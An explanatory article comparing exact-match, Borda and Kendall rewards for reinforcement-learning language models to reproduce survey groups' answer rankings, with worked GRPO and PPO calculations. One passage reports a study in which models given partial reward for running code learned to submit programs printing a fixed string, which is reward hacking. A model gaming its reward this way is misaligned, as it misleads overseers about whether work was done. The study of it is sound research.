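# Borda, Kendall and exact-match rewards for training language models to reproduce group preference rankings

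## Training a model to reproduce a group's ranking

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and developers usually train it further so that its output suits its users. One branch of this work, pluralistic alignment, accounts for differences in what people want. Ranking is a small, well-defined task within it. The model receives a survey question with a fixed list of answers and must write them in the order that a group of people, such as a country's population, prefers. The training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, a program assigns it a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely.

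The reward has to turn the agreement between two orderings into one number, and designs differ in how much credit they give an ordering that is partly right. An exact-match reward gives 1 for a completely correct ordering and 0 for anything else. A position-match Borda reward gives credit for each answer in its correct place, with more credit for places near the top. A Kendall reward counts how many pairs of answers are in the right order. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs*, trained a small model with each of the three (they call exact match the "binary" reward).

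### One question, from prompt to score

The example prompt in that paper uses a survey question about Germany's influence in the European Union. The possible answers are A, Germany has too much influence; B, too little; C, about the right amount; and D, "DK/Refused", the survey code for people who did not know or would not answer. The model must rank all four by "what a typical group would most likely choose" and return only the letters, as in B,C,A,D. A program then computes the reward by comparing this ranking with the group's own.

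The string B,C,A,D only illustrates the format and doesn't describe European opinion well. Pew Research Center's *Germany and Merkel Receive High Marks Internationally in Chancellor's Last Year* (2021) reports that across seven EU countries, a median of 54% said Germany had about the right amount of influence, 35% said too much and 4% said too little. A country with those figures would rank C (about right) first, A (too much) next and B (too little) well behind. Greece would put A first, since 86% of Greeks in the same survey said Germany had too much influence. European countries were also divided in a 2017 Pew Research Center report, where "too much" was the prevailing view in five of nine European nations, while 72% in both the Netherlands and Sweden thought the amount was about right.

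The correct answer therefore depends on the group, but the prompt doesn't specify a country, so one output is compared with many different target rankings. Most of the discussion below covers a single group, because the three rewards are easiest to understand in that case. A separate section covers the conflict between groups.

### Where the target ranking comes from

The data come from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,556 multiple-choice opinion survey questions that Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built for *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Of these questions, 2,203 come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each country and question, the collection gives the fraction of people answering the question who chose each option. In the ranking experiments, each country counts as one group.

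A second collection, OpinionQA, covers groups within the United States. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced it, using 15 Pew polls with thousands of respondents each and computing the share of people who chose each answer in 60 demographic groups. Later work on group preferences often uses a subset of 22 groups and 500 questions on which the groups frequently disagree. OpinionQA's answer options mostly lie on a scale, such as from "a great deal" to "not at all", while those in GlobalOpinionQA often have no natural order.

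In *APPA*, a follow-up to the comparison study, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) turn the shares into a ranking by sorting them from largest to smallest. They note that this requires "no additional annotation". The method is attractive because researchers can use decades of existing polls instead of recruiting people to produce rankings.

Each country answered only some of the poll questions, so many country-question pairs have no shares to sort. Both ranking studies therefore take their shares from a predictor called PluralLLM.

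PluralLLM is a small neural network that predicts what share of a group chooses each answer to a survey question. Its design comes from *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023). A separate language model first converts each question, joined with one of its possible answers, into a list of numbers that represents the text. The network receives many such lists for one group, with the true shares for some questions and zeros in place of the shares it must predict for the others. The shares for a question's answers are either all given or all withheld, so the network cannot use the share of one answer to predict another. A final step makes the predicted shares for each question add up to 1. Training repeats this process with different groups and different random divisions of the questions. The trained network can then use a handful of a group's known opinions to estimate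 the rest, even for a group that was not in the training data.

*PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) trains the same network with federated learning, which leaves the raw survey data with each group. Whereas the original design gives one computer every group's answers, here each group trains its own copy of the network on its own answers and sends only the resulting parameters to a server. The server averages the parameters, giving more weight to groups with more data, and returns the average for another round. Federated training does not seem to have hurt performance, since the mean score for matching the opinions of unfamiliar groups was about 4% higher than with central training.

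For the ranking task, the researchers freeze the finished predictor. It takes a few of a country's known answers as context and predicts the share for each answer to the question the language model has just worked on. Sorting those shares gives the target ranking, so the language model is graded against an estimate of a survey result. *APPA* calls the predicted shares a proxy for the truth. An error of a few percentage points doesn't change the ranking when the shares are far apart, but it can reverse two answers that are nearly tied.

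### What the ordering means

The running example is an invented country where 41% of respondents say Germany has too much influence (A), 39% say too little (B), 15% say about right (C) and 5% give no opinion (D). Sorting the options from most to least chosen gives the target ranking A,B,C,D.

Sorting the answers by share ranks them by popularity as a first choice. It doesn't show that the country likes A best, then B, then C, because each respondent picked only one of the four answers. Suppose, plausibly, that people who say "too much" prefer "about right" to "too little", and that people who say "too little" prefer "about right" to "too much". Then 56% of the country (41 + 15) prefer C to B, against 39% who prefer B to C, and 54% (39 + 15) prefer C to A, against 41%. The middle answer beats both of its rivals head to head but comes third in the target. None of the survey papers makes this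 calculation, and it rests on invented shares and an assumption about second choices, but it is enough to show that the order of the shares can differ from the order of the group's preferences.

The prompt in the comparison study mixes the two. It describes the ranking as "from most to least preferred" and also as ordered by what a group would most likely choose. Only the second description matches how the target is made.

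Sorting also discards the margins between options. Shares of 41, 39, 15 and 5 percent give the ranking A,B,C,D, and so do shares of 90, 5, 3 and 2 percent. A model that writes B,A,C,D reverses options separated by two points in one country and 85 points in the other, but any reward based only on the two orderings must score both mistakes the same. Srewa and colleagues ran a companion task that preserves the margins by having the model write the four shares.

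GlobalOpinionQA often lists "DK/Refused" among the options, as in option D here, so a non-answer is ranked as if it were an opinion. To rank it correctly, the model has to predict whether more people declined to answer than chose an unpopular option. The two counts could be close on the Germany item, since so few Europeans said "too little". Other measures handle refusals differently. For OpinionQA, Zhao and colleagues exclude the refusal option when they count a question's answer options.

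A last limitation comes from using a national ranking at all. Durmus and colleagues concede that averaging over a country hides large differences of opinion within it, and say it is unclear how to handle this dissent. In the running example, 59% of respondents did not choose the top answer.

The task still has some use. The target is a definite, checkable fact about a survey (or a prediction of one), and a model that reproduces it has captured something about the group, though less than the word "preference" suggests.

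### From a reward to an update

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. The Germany item has four answers, which can be ordered in 24 ways, so the policy assigns a probability to each ordering and leaves some for malformed replies. Training samples outputs from the policy, scores them, and shifts probability from some orderings to others.

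The update depends on each output's advantage, which is how much better the output scored than expected. A positive advantage raises the output's probability and a negative one lowers it, and the further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change. The raw reward isn't enough to determine the direction of the change, because a score of 0.5 is better than expected for a model that usually earns 0.2 on such questions but worse than expected for one that usually earns 0.8.

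Two algorithms matter here, and they differ in where the expectation comes from. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network to predict the reward. Leaving aside some smoothing, the advantage is the reward received minus the reward predicted. PPO also limits how much an update can gain from changing an output's probability: in the ranking experiments the incentive to move further disappears once the probability has changed by about 20%. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) needs no second network. It samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares them with one another. If the outputs earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of output i is

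Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁…r_G) / (standard deviation of r₁…r_G).

The "group" in GRPO's name is this set of sampled outputs, not a group of people. When all the outputs earn the same reward, the advantage formula gives zero divided by zero. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, set the advantage to 0 in that case, so the prompt contributes nothing to the push towards higher rewards.

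Both algorithms normally include a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from a frozen reference model to increase its reward. The reference is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ, multiplied by a coefficient (0.05 in both ranking studies).

The ranking studies use PPO with whitening, which rescales the rewards across a batch of outputs to a standard spread before each update, usually after subtracting their mean. GRPO does the same across the outputs for a single prompt.

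This rescaling gives the same result for two rewards that differ only by a positive factor a and an added constant b, as Vojnovic and Yun point out for GRPO's advantages. If every reward r becomes a·r + b, the mean becomes a·mean + b, so b cancels when the mean is subtracted. The standard deviation is multiplied by a, so a cancels in the division.

*APPA*, for example, uses a training reward of 0.85 times the ranking reward plus 0.15 times a format score. For rankings, the format score is the fraction of the required letters that the model supplied without duplicates. When every output in a batch is well formed, the format score is always 1, so the total reward is 0.85·r + 0.15, where r is the ranking reward. Whitening removes the factor of 0.85 and the constant 0.15, so for a single group the update is the same as it would be with the ranking reward alone.

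For a single group, then, it is immaterial that Kendall's measure runs from −1 to 1 while the other two run from 0 to 1. The spacing of the values in between is another matter. Take three outputs, one perfect, one partly right and one as bad as possible:

| Rewards of the three outputs | Advantages after centring and rescaling |
|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 1, 0, −1 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
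| 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.82, 0.59, −1.41 |

Stretching the range from the first row to the second changes nothing. Moving the middle value from 0.5 to 0.9 turns an output that training would have left alone into one that it actively encourages. (With only two outputs per prompt even the spacing drops out of GRPO, whose advantages are then +1 for the better output and −1 for the worse, whatever the gap.)

Whether the reward's range cancels also depends on how the program applies the KL penalty. GRPO keeps the penalty separate from the advantage, so the range cancels completely. PPO implementations commonly subtract the penalty from the reward. The range still cancels if the program whitens the ranking scores before subtracting the penalty, but if it subtracts the penalty first, a reward with twice the range counts twice as much relative to the same penalty. The range can also matter when a program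 combines rewards from several groups before whitening them.

### With two answers the rewards coincide

Some survey questions offer only two answers. For example, one question in GlobalOpinionQA asks whether banning Muslim head scarves in public places is a good idea or a bad idea. When the number of answers to be ranked, K, is 2, the only possible outputs are the target ranking and its reverse. Exact match gives 1 for the target and 0 for the reverse. The position-match Borda reward does the same, because two answers are either both in place or both out of place. Kendall's measure compares a single pair and gives 1 or −1, which is twice the exact-match reward minus 1. By the argument above, centring and rescaling turn all three rewards into identical advantages, so an experiment on two-answer questions cannot distinguish between them.

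The three rewards differ when the target is A,B,C and the model writes A,C,B. The exact-match reward is 0. The position-match Borda reward weights the three places 3, 2 and 1, and only the first place is correct, so the reward is 3/6, or 0.5. Kendall's measure compares pairs, and two are in the right order and one is in the wrong order, so the reward is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. This corresponds to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1.

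## The exact-match reward

In the running example, where the target is A,B,C,D, the exact-match reward is 1 for that ranking and 0 for any of the other 23 orderings. A,B,D,C, which only swaps the two least popular answers, scores the same as the complete reversal D,C,B,A.

### The chance of a correct guess

K answers can be ordered in K! = K × (K − 1) × … × 1 ways, so a model that orders them at random earns the reward with probability 1/K!. *Thinking in Structures* (2026), a spatial reasoning benchmark, uses the same chance rate for its ordering questions. It adds a pairwise score because exact match can be "overly harsh" on a nearly correct order.

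GRPO samples several outputs per prompt, so the relevant quantity is the probability that at least one is right. For eight independent random guesses, this is 1 − (1 − 1/K!)⁸.

| Answers | Possible orders | Chance per guess | At least one right in eight | Guesses for an even chance of one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1/6 | 77% | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 1/24 | 29% | 17 |
| 5 | 120 | 1/120 | 6.5% | 83 |
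| 6 | 720 | 1/720 | 1.1% | 499 |

The table shows how steeply the difficulty of an exact match rises with each added answer. Its figures are calculated, not taken from a study, and they assume random guessing, which a real model doesn't do.

### Prompts with equal rewards

If all eight outputs are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing about ranking from that prompt. At the chance rate, this happens on 71% of four-answer prompts and 99% of six-answer prompts. *ExTra* (2026) proves that only the KL penalty, if the program uses one, then affects the update. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this by training only on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had either always solved or always failed in 512 attempts. The KL penalty dominated the updates, so training mostly held the model close to its starting point.

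When one of the eight outputs is right, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The correct ranking gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the others gets about −0.38. This pushes the model strongly towards the correct ranking, but it discourages all seven wrong rankings equally, so if the correct ranking is A,B,C,D, then A,B,D,C gets the same advantage as D,C,B,A.

*SCOPE-RL* (2026) proposes tracking the fraction of prompts whose sampled rewards vary as a diagnostic. With a 0/1 reward, a prompt drops out when its outputs are all wrong or all right, so the problem returns once the model has mastered a question. The fraction differs a lot between tasks. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a model to judge image quality, 15.75% of 20,832 sampled groups had equal rewards, far below the 71% expected from random guessing on four-answer rankings.

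*DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO, avoids equal-reward groups by discarding prompts on which the outputs are all right or all wrong and drawing new ones until the batch is full. In *MR-IQA-2* this removed every equal-reward group and slightly improved accuracy, but it took 1.866 times as many samples and about 40% more training time, and the researchers kept ordinary GRPO as their default. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), however, reports that with eight outputs per prompt, resampling held accuracy back after it peaked at around step 75.

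For rankings, the number of samples needed would depend heavily on the length of the list. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the expected number of samples needed to get both a success and a failure from a prompt as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the chance of success. At the chance rates above, this is about 24 samples for four answers, 120 for five and 720 for six. Discarding prompts instead would leave mostly questions with few answers. If a model guessed randomly on equal numbers of four-answer and six-answer prompts, about 26 four-answer prompts would be kept for each six-answer prompt.

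### PPO and the supervised start

Because PPO compares each reward with a prediction, a prompt with no correct output still has some effect on training. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) points out that with a 0/1 reward, this prediction estimates the chance of a correct answer. If the network predicts 0.04, a wrong ranking has an advantage of −0.04 and a correct one has an advantage of 0.96. But the small penalty is the same for every wrong ranking, and it approaches zero as the prediction does.

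PPO can recover a little partial credit because it predicts the reward again before each piece of text. Suppose the target is A,B,C,D, the model orders the letters at random and the predictions are perfect. The chance of an exact match is 1/24 at the start, rises to 1/6 once the model has written A, and drops to 0 if it then writes C. With the smoothing setting that both ranking studies use, the advantage would be about −0.17 for the misplaced C and −0.03 for the correct A. A wrong first letter would get about −0.04, so the credit for the A is slight. The prediction network also has to learn that A belongs first, which under exact match it can do only from entirely correct rankings.

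Srewa and colleagues start PPO from a model that has already had supervised training on survey answers. That model matched the target ranking on an average of 31% of test questions, compared with the 4% expected from ordering four answers at random. Whether this solves the sparsity problem depends on how the successes are distributed across questions. If the model had a 31% chance on every question, eight samples would include a correct ranking 95% of the time. If it always succeeded on 31% of the questions and never on the rest, it would have the same average, but all samples for a given question would receive the same reward.

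Real models presumably fall between these extremes, and the sampling settings in the ranking studies move them towards the second. Both studies sample at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely choices even more likely. A letter that the model would otherwise choose 10% of the time over a single alternative is chosen only 2.5% of the time. This makes the outputs more consistent, but the exact-match reward depends on the model sometimes departing from its usual answer and happening to be right.

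Training can fail when there are no such departures. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studied a puzzle in which ten paths of ten nodes lead out from a centre and the model must write out the one that reaches a given endpoint. The 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved it, and a GRPO variant and three methods meant for sparse rewards all finished with a success rate of zero. All four methods worked on a smaller puzzle that the model initially solved about 20% of the time.

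Mixing in an equal number of medium-sized puzzles, with five paths of five nodes, eventually let the model solve the large ones with no change to the algorithm. Other easy puzzles didn't help. When the added puzzles had only two paths, the model learned to check two and stop. A survey collection naturally includes easier examples, the questions with two or three answers, but this result gives some reason to doubt that practice on them would always carry over to longer lists.

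The three failed methods don't show that partial credit is useless in this situation. Two of them credited intermediate steps according to whether later attempts succeeded, so when no attempt succeeded they had little or no useful credit to give. The position-match Borda and Kendall rewards compare a wrong ranking directly with the target, so they can give two wrong rankings different scores even if the model has never produced the right one.

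### Adding a format reward

In *APPA*, Srewa and colleagues gave the format score a 15% weight because the model otherwise often wrote invalid responses. Their ranking score was position-match Borda. If exact match replaced it, the ranking score would be 0 for every output on a prompt with no correct output, and only the format score could vary.

Suppose GRPO samples eight wrong rankings. Seven list all four letters, and the eighth repeats one, so its format score is 0.75. The total rewards are 0.15 for the seven and 0.1125 for the eighth. The gap is small, but GRPO rescales rewards within each prompt, so the seven get advantages of 0.38 and the eighth gets −2.65. These are the advantages from the case of one correct ranking in eight with the signs reversed, so the update is just as large, but it depends only on format. It also makes the seven wrong rankings more likely, including D,C,B,A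 if that was among them.

*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) gives the general algebra for a reward that mixes accuracy with a second component, in that case answer diversity. When all the answers to a prompt are equally accurate, the second component supplies all of the variation in reward. The researchers wanted this effect to keep training going. The distortion is milder under PPO because whitening covers a whole batch, and a few correct rankings elsewhere in the batch make a format gap of 0.04 small by comparison.

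The effect ends once every output is well formed. In *APPA* this would have happened almost immediately for Gemma-2-2B, which scored 0.999 on format for GlobalOpinionQA rankings before any training. Llama-3.2-3B started at 0.771 and finished at 0.969, so it could have kept learning format from prompts with no correct ranking throughout training. This can help a model that can't yet follow the instructions. *ProRank* (Li, Shakir and colleagues, 2025) combines a format reward with a right-or-wrong relevance reward, partly to get small models to answer in the required form.

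A larger reward for merely acceptable output can make the trained model worse. *Agnostics* (2025), a project on training models to write code in any programming language, tried a reward of 0.2 for programs that ran without an error but produced the wrong output, and kept the reward of 1 for programs that passed every test. The resulting models solved fewer problems than a comparison model. During training, they often called their answer a "draft" and submitted a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string.

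### Reasons to pay only for a perfect ranking

Used alone, exact match rules out that kind of exploitation because a wrong ranking gets no reward. The designer also doesn't have to decide how much more first place should count than third. The average score over a set of questions is easy to interpret because it is the share of questions for which the model got the whole ranking right.

With a single target, all three rewards are highest when the model outputs that target, so they differ only in how they guide the model towards it. This changes when several groups have different targets. Exact match is the natural choice if only a fully correct order is useful, as when a machine will carry out steps in the order given. *TASE* (2025), which trains models on tasks that require close attention to individual characters and words, similarly argues for all-or-nothing rewards where small deviations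 change the outcome or partial credit would mislead.

Survey rankings don't fit that description well. Someone who wants to know a country's two most common opinions isn't affected if the model confuses the third answer with "DK/Refused". The better argument for exact match here is practical, since training on it might get more rankings exactly right than training on partial credit. Experiments on other tasks give some idea of when that could happen.

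### Partial credit in other tasks

The closest evidence comes from *Visual Jigsaw Post-Training Improves MLLMs* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write out the correct order of nine shuffled pieces of an image. Nine pieces have 362,880 possible orders, so sixteen random guesses per prompt would include the right one about once in 23,000 prompts. The model failed to learn the task with a purely binary reward. It succeeded with a reward of 1 for a perfect order and otherwise 0.2 times the fraction of pieces in the right place. The best imperfect order has seven pieces in place, because a misplaced piece always displaces another, and earns only 0.16. The partial credit therefore lets the model learn from imperfect answers early on, while the much larger reward for a perfect order still strongly favors getting everything right.

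Yang, Yu and Wei (2026), in *Learning to Group and Order*, use the same kind of discount for a harder puzzle that mixes the pieces of two images. *DiffThinker* (2025) also uses partial rewards for its jigsaw and planning tasks, on the grounds that exact match gave too sparse a signal. But these puzzles are far longer than a four-answer survey question, and a result for a puzzle with 362,880 possible orders is weak evidence about a question with 24.

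Success can be just as rare in tasks without a long list. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a pass/fail reward that only 21 of 6,000 answers received. Six answers were sampled per prompt, so at least 97.9% of the groups had no success. Some unrewarded answers had met the vast majority of the grading criteria, with scores as high as 0.92 out of 1. Two graded versions of the reward gave some credit to 62.2% of answers.

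When success is common, the choice between exact-match and graded rewards seems to matter much less. *Knowing When to Ask* reports a PPO experiment on question answering that changed only the reward, from exact match to a graded reward based on how many words the answer shared with the correct one. Average accuracy was 48.0% with exact match and 48.2% with the graded reward. A model that answers nearly half of its questions correctly has plenty of successes to learn from. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), rewarding the share of tests passed sped up early learning compared with rewarding only code that passed every test. By the end of training, it was only slightly better on a single attempt, and it was worse when measured by whether any of a larger number of attempts succeeded.

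Other comparisons have mixed results. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) finds consistent gains from a softened version of exact match. *MENLO* (2025), on judging text quality in 47 languages, reports a gain of 2.3 points over exact match, but that gain comes from near-miss credit and a second bonus combined. *R3S* (2026), on multilingual mathematics, finds that a binary reward for translations scored slightly higher than a graded one, at 47.4% against 46.8%. *R3S* attributes this to the finer grades coming from a few noisy trials and carrying little extra information.

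Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain how partial credit can slow learning even when the grades are accurate. In their simplified model of training, the model's score for an output grows at a rate equal to the output's probability times its advantage. Suppose a model writes one near miss 50% of the time and the correct ranking 1% of the time. If the near miss earns 0.8 and all other wrong rankings earn 0, the average reward is 0.41. The near miss's score then grows at 0.5 × 0.39, or 0.195, while the correct ranking's score grows at 0.01 × 0.59, or about 0.006, so the model can get stuck on the near miss. Under exact match, the near miss's score shrinks and the correct ranking's score grows. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay caused by partial credit can be arbitrarily long if the correct output is rare enough at the start.

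Their proof assumes that training takes every possible output into account. With eight samples per prompt, a ranking with 1% probability appears on only about 8% of prompts, so a model trained with exact match would avoid the trap but learn slowly. Shang and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO to satisfy two writing instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier at first, a reward of 0.5 for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while a binary reward let it learn both. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work well. In some exceptions, partial credit succeeded on an unequal pair and the binary reward failed.

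Near misses in a ranking may be less of a trap than in this theory's worst case. The proof treats outputs as unrelated, but Shang and colleagues show that attraction to a mediocre output need not block progress when that output resembles the best one. The rankings A,B,D,C and A,B,C,D begin with the same two letters, so training that makes the first ranking more likely also makes the opening half of the second more likely.

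## The position-weighted Borda reward and the Borda count

The position-match Borda reward gives partial credit for each answer in exactly the right place. With K answers, first place has a weight of K, second place K − 1, and so on down to 1 for last place. As Srewa and colleagues define it, the reward is

r = (K·m₁ + (K − 1)·m₂ + … + 1·m_K) / (K(K + 1)/2),

where mₖ is 1 if the model's ranking and the target have the same answer in place k, and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the sum of all the weights, so a perfect ranking earns 1 and a ranking with nothing in the right place earns 0.

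The original notation is slightly ambiguous. It compares the kth entry of "rank(prediction)" with the kth entry of "rank(target)". If these are ordered lists of answers, the kth entry is the answer in place k, which gives the formula above. But statisticians often use "rank" for a list of rank numbers, in which case the kth entry would be the rank of the kth option on the questionnaire. The weights would then depend on each option's letter, and option A would carry the largest weight even in a country where hardly anyone chose it.

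The difference shows up when the target is C,A,B. The ranking C,B,A has only C in the correct place, and B,A,C has only A in the correct place. If the weights are assigned to places, these rankings receive 0.5 and 0.33. If the weights are assigned to letters, they receive 0.17 and 0.5, so putting A correctly in second place gives three times the reward of putting C correctly in first.

The papers' wording suggests that the weights apply to places in the ranking. The comparison study calls the reward "position-weighted", and in *APPA*, Srewa and colleagues describe it as rewarding correct placement of higher-ranked options more than lower-ranked ones. The examples below use a target in alphabetical order, so both versions of the formula give the same scores.

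### Six rankings of three answers

With three answers the weights are 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 6. If the target is A, B, C, the six possible rankings earn the following rewards.

| Model's ranking | Answers in the right place | Weight earned | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A,B,C | A, B and C | 6 | 1 |
| A,C,B | A | 3 | 0.5 |
| C,B,A | B | 2 | 0.33 |
| B,A,C | C | 1 | 0.17 |
| B,C,A | none | 0 | 0 |
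| C,A,B | none | 0 | 0 |

The complete reversal, C,B,A, gets twice the reward of B,A,C, which only swaps the two most popular answers. Reversing a list of three leaves the middle answer in place, for a weight of 2. Swapping the top two leaves only the last answer in place, for a weight of 1.

The Borda weights are only partly responsible for a complete reversal outscoring a smaller error. Wu and colleagues' jigsaw reward also counted pieces in the right place, but weighted every place equally. With equal weights, A,C,B, C,B,A and B,A,C would all earn a third, because each has one answer in the correct place. The reversal, C,B,A, would therefore tie with the two orders that only swap neighboring answers, and the Borda weights then put it ahead of B,A,C.

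This oddity occurs only in lists of three. With five answers, swapping the top two earns 0.4 and a complete reversal earns 0.2. But a related problem affects every list with an odd number of answers. If the model moves only the last answer to the front and keeps the others in order, as in C,A,B or E,A,B,C,D, every answer is in the wrong place and the reward is 0. That is less than a complete reversal earns, which is 1/K because the middle answer stays in place.

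A random ranking also scores 1/K on average, since each place has a one in K chance of holding the right answer. Average scores should be compared with that baseline, which is 0.5 for two answers, 0.33 for three and 0.25 for four.

Suppose GRPO samples each of the six rankings once. The mean reward is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.35. The correct ranking gets an advantage of 1.92 and A,C,B gets 0.48. The reversal gets 0, so training doesn't push its probability up or down, while B,A,C gets −0.48 and becomes less likely. A model that has had supervised training probably writes few reversals. The low reward for B,A,C is more likely to matter in practice because swapping the top two answers is an easy mistake.

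Even so, the reward largely avoids the main weakness of exact match. With four answers, 15 of the 24 possible rankings have at least one answer in place. Eight random guesses would all earn nothing on about 0.04% of prompts, whereas they would all fail an exact match on 71%. With six answers the figures are 0.03% and 99%. (These are calculations for random guessing, not experimental results.)

In *APPA*, Srewa and colleagues say they chose this reward because it is more informative than exact match, and more stable than Kendall's measure when a question has few options. The table supports the first claim, since the reward separates the six rankings into five levels and exact match into only two. *APPA* doesn't test the second claim, because all its ranking runs use the Borda reward.

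### How the Borda count works

The Borda reward is named after the Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician and naval engineer, proposed in 1770. Each voter ranks all the candidates. In the modern version, a voter's first choice among K candidates receives K − 1 points, the second K − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last. The candidate with the most points wins.

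A candidate's points on one ballot equal the number of rivals the voter ranks below it. Its total is therefore the number of head-to-head comparisons it wins across all voters and rivals.

The Borda count ranks the options in the running example differently from a count of first choices. In that example, 41% chose A (too much influence), 39% chose B (too little) and 15% chose C (about right). The scores below leave out the 5% with no opinion and again assume that supporters of A and of B both have C as their second choice. For every 100 people surveyed, C receives 41 + 39 points from supporters of A and B and 2 × 15 from its own supporters, 110 in total. A receives 82 points from its supporters and at most 15 more from supporters of C who rank it second, so it can't exceed 97. B can't exceed 93. The Borda count therefore puts C first, although C is third in the target ranking.

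*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) expresses the same idea as a probability, defining a reply's Borda score as its expected chance of being preferred to a randomly drawn alternative. In the example, C's score against the other two answers is 110/190, or 58%, and A's is at most 51%.

Developers often train language models using a reward model, which scores replies and is itself trained on people's choices between pairs of replies. The same paper shows that, under certain conditions, this reward model ranks replies exactly by their Borda scores. Ranking by Borda score favors replies that most people find acceptable. The classic objection, which the paper also notes, is that it can favor bland replies over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

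The position-match reward shares little with the Borda count beyond its weights. A candidate that slips from first place to second on a ballot loses one point in a Borda count, whereas an answer that slips the same way loses its entire weight under the position-match reward. An experiment with the position-match reward therefore does not test the Borda count.

Shifting every weight by the same amount also affects the two methods differently. Borda gave the last candidate 1 point and the first K points, and observed that the number of points for last place doesn't matter if every voter ranks every candidate. Adding a point to every candidate on every ballot cannot change the winner. But changing the position-match weights from 3, 2, 1 to 2, 1, 0 raises the reward for A,C,B from 0.5 to 0.67 and lowers the reward for B,A,C from 0.17 to 0.

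### From Borda points to Spearman's correlation

A reward can also use Borda points to credit an answer ranked one place off. It treats the target and the model's ranking as two ballots. The target A,B,C gives A 2 points, B 1 and C 0, and the model's ranking assigns points the same way. The reward multiplies each answer's two scores and adds the products. The sum measures how well the ballots agree.

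If the model ranks them B,A,C, B gets 2 points, A gets 1 and C gets 0. The products are 2 × 1 for A, 1 × 2 for B and 0 for C, so the sum is 4. A perfect ranking sums to 5, and its reversal sums to 1.

Subtracting 3 and dividing by 2 turns these sums into Spearman's rank correlation, a standard statistic that runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical orders. A similar conversion, with different constants, works for longer lists. Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks. An answer's Borda points are K minus its rank, so using points instead of ranks reverses both scales and leaves the correlation unchanged. Every complete ranking of K answers uses the same set of points, which fixes the mean and the spread, so the correlation depends only on the sum of products.

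The usual formula, when there are no ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (K(K² − 1)),

where d is the number of places between an answer's position in the model's ranking and its position in the target. In B,A,C, two answers are one place off, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/24, or 0.5.

The next table scores the six rankings both ways. The advantages again assume that GRPO samples each ranking once.

| Model's ranking | Position-match Borda reward | Advantage | Sum of products | Spearman's correlation | Advantage |
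|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A,B,C | 1 | 1.92 | 5 | 1 | 1.41 |
| A,C,B | 0.5 | 0.48 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| B,A,C | 0.17 | −0.48 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| B,C,A | 0 | −0.96 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.71 |
| C,A,B | 0 | −0.96 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.71 |
| C,B,A | 0.33 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1.41 |

With Spearman's correlation, the reversal falls from third place to last. The advantage of B,A,C also changes sign, so training would encourage a ranking that the position-match reward discourages. For a single group, a program could skip the conversion and use the raw sum of products, because whitening removes the difference in scale.

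The correlation does not give extra weight to the top of the ranking, however. Swapping the first two answers and swapping the last two both give 0.5. First place earns more Borda points than second, but neighboring places always differ by one point, so swapping neighbors lowers the correlation by the same amount anywhere in the list. Larger errors lower it disproportionately more, since an answer two places off adds four times as much to Σd² as an answer one place off.

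The position-match reward therefore departs from the Borda count by giving no credit for near misses and by giving extra weight to the top ranks, which agreement between Borda points doesn't do. A designer might want the extra weight but still want to give credit for near misses. Neither ranking study trained a model with Spearman's correlation, so there is no direct evidence that it would work better on survey questions.

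### Ranking the model's own replies

Reinforcement learning can also use ranks when a task has no target ranking. To train a model to summarize a post, for example, the program can sample several summaries, rank them from best to worst and reward each according to its place.

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, do this with a variant of GRPO called Group Ordinal Policy Optimization. A reward model scores the G replies to a prompt, and the algorithm keeps only their order. The reply with rank ρ (1 for the best) gets the advantage

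A = 2 − 4(ρ − 1)/(G − 1).

With eight replies, the advantages are 2, 1.43, 0.86, 0.29, −0.29, −0.86, −1.43 and −2. These are rescaled Borda counts with the reward model as the only voter. A reply ranked ρ among G replies beats G − ρ others, which is its Borda count. Multiplying that count by 4/(G − 1) and subtracting 2 gives the advantage.

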